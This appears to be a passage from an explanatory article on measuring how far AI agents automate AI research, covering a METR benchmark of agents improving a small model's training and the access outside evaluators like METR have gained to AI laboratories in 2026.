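The agents' gain is therefore more reliable than the horizon. It is also useful evidence about delays. An agent working alone has no colleagues to persuade and no organisation to change, so slow adoption cannot explain why the agents gained so little. However, the record they started from already included some improvements by AI, so other agents may have found some of the easy gains. METR (2026) had also cautioned in April that training such a small model may be very different from working on the largest ones.

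Laboratories mostly use agents to help people, and the test doesn't measure how much they help. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test also omitted the newest models at the time, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether agents are getting past the point where they now stall. If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the expenditure horizon would no longer exist. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automated research by many definitions.

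### Who could run these tests?

Outside researchers can run developer trials and the NanoGPT test, but only laboratories can supply their spending shares, give randomly chosen teams an unreleased model or reassign thousands of chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Someone would still have to check the figures, since a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated.

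Outsiders have gained much more access to AI companies during 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and see some private information for a risk report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

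These researchers still partly depend on the companies. KSL reports that METR takes donations but no payment for its work, while AI companies give it free access to their models. Researchers who can see a company's records also can't decide which team gets a new model or more chips. Anthropic would have to let them, and accept that some teams would work more slowly for a while. A lottery for early access would probably disrupt Anthropic the least, because every team would eventually get the new model.
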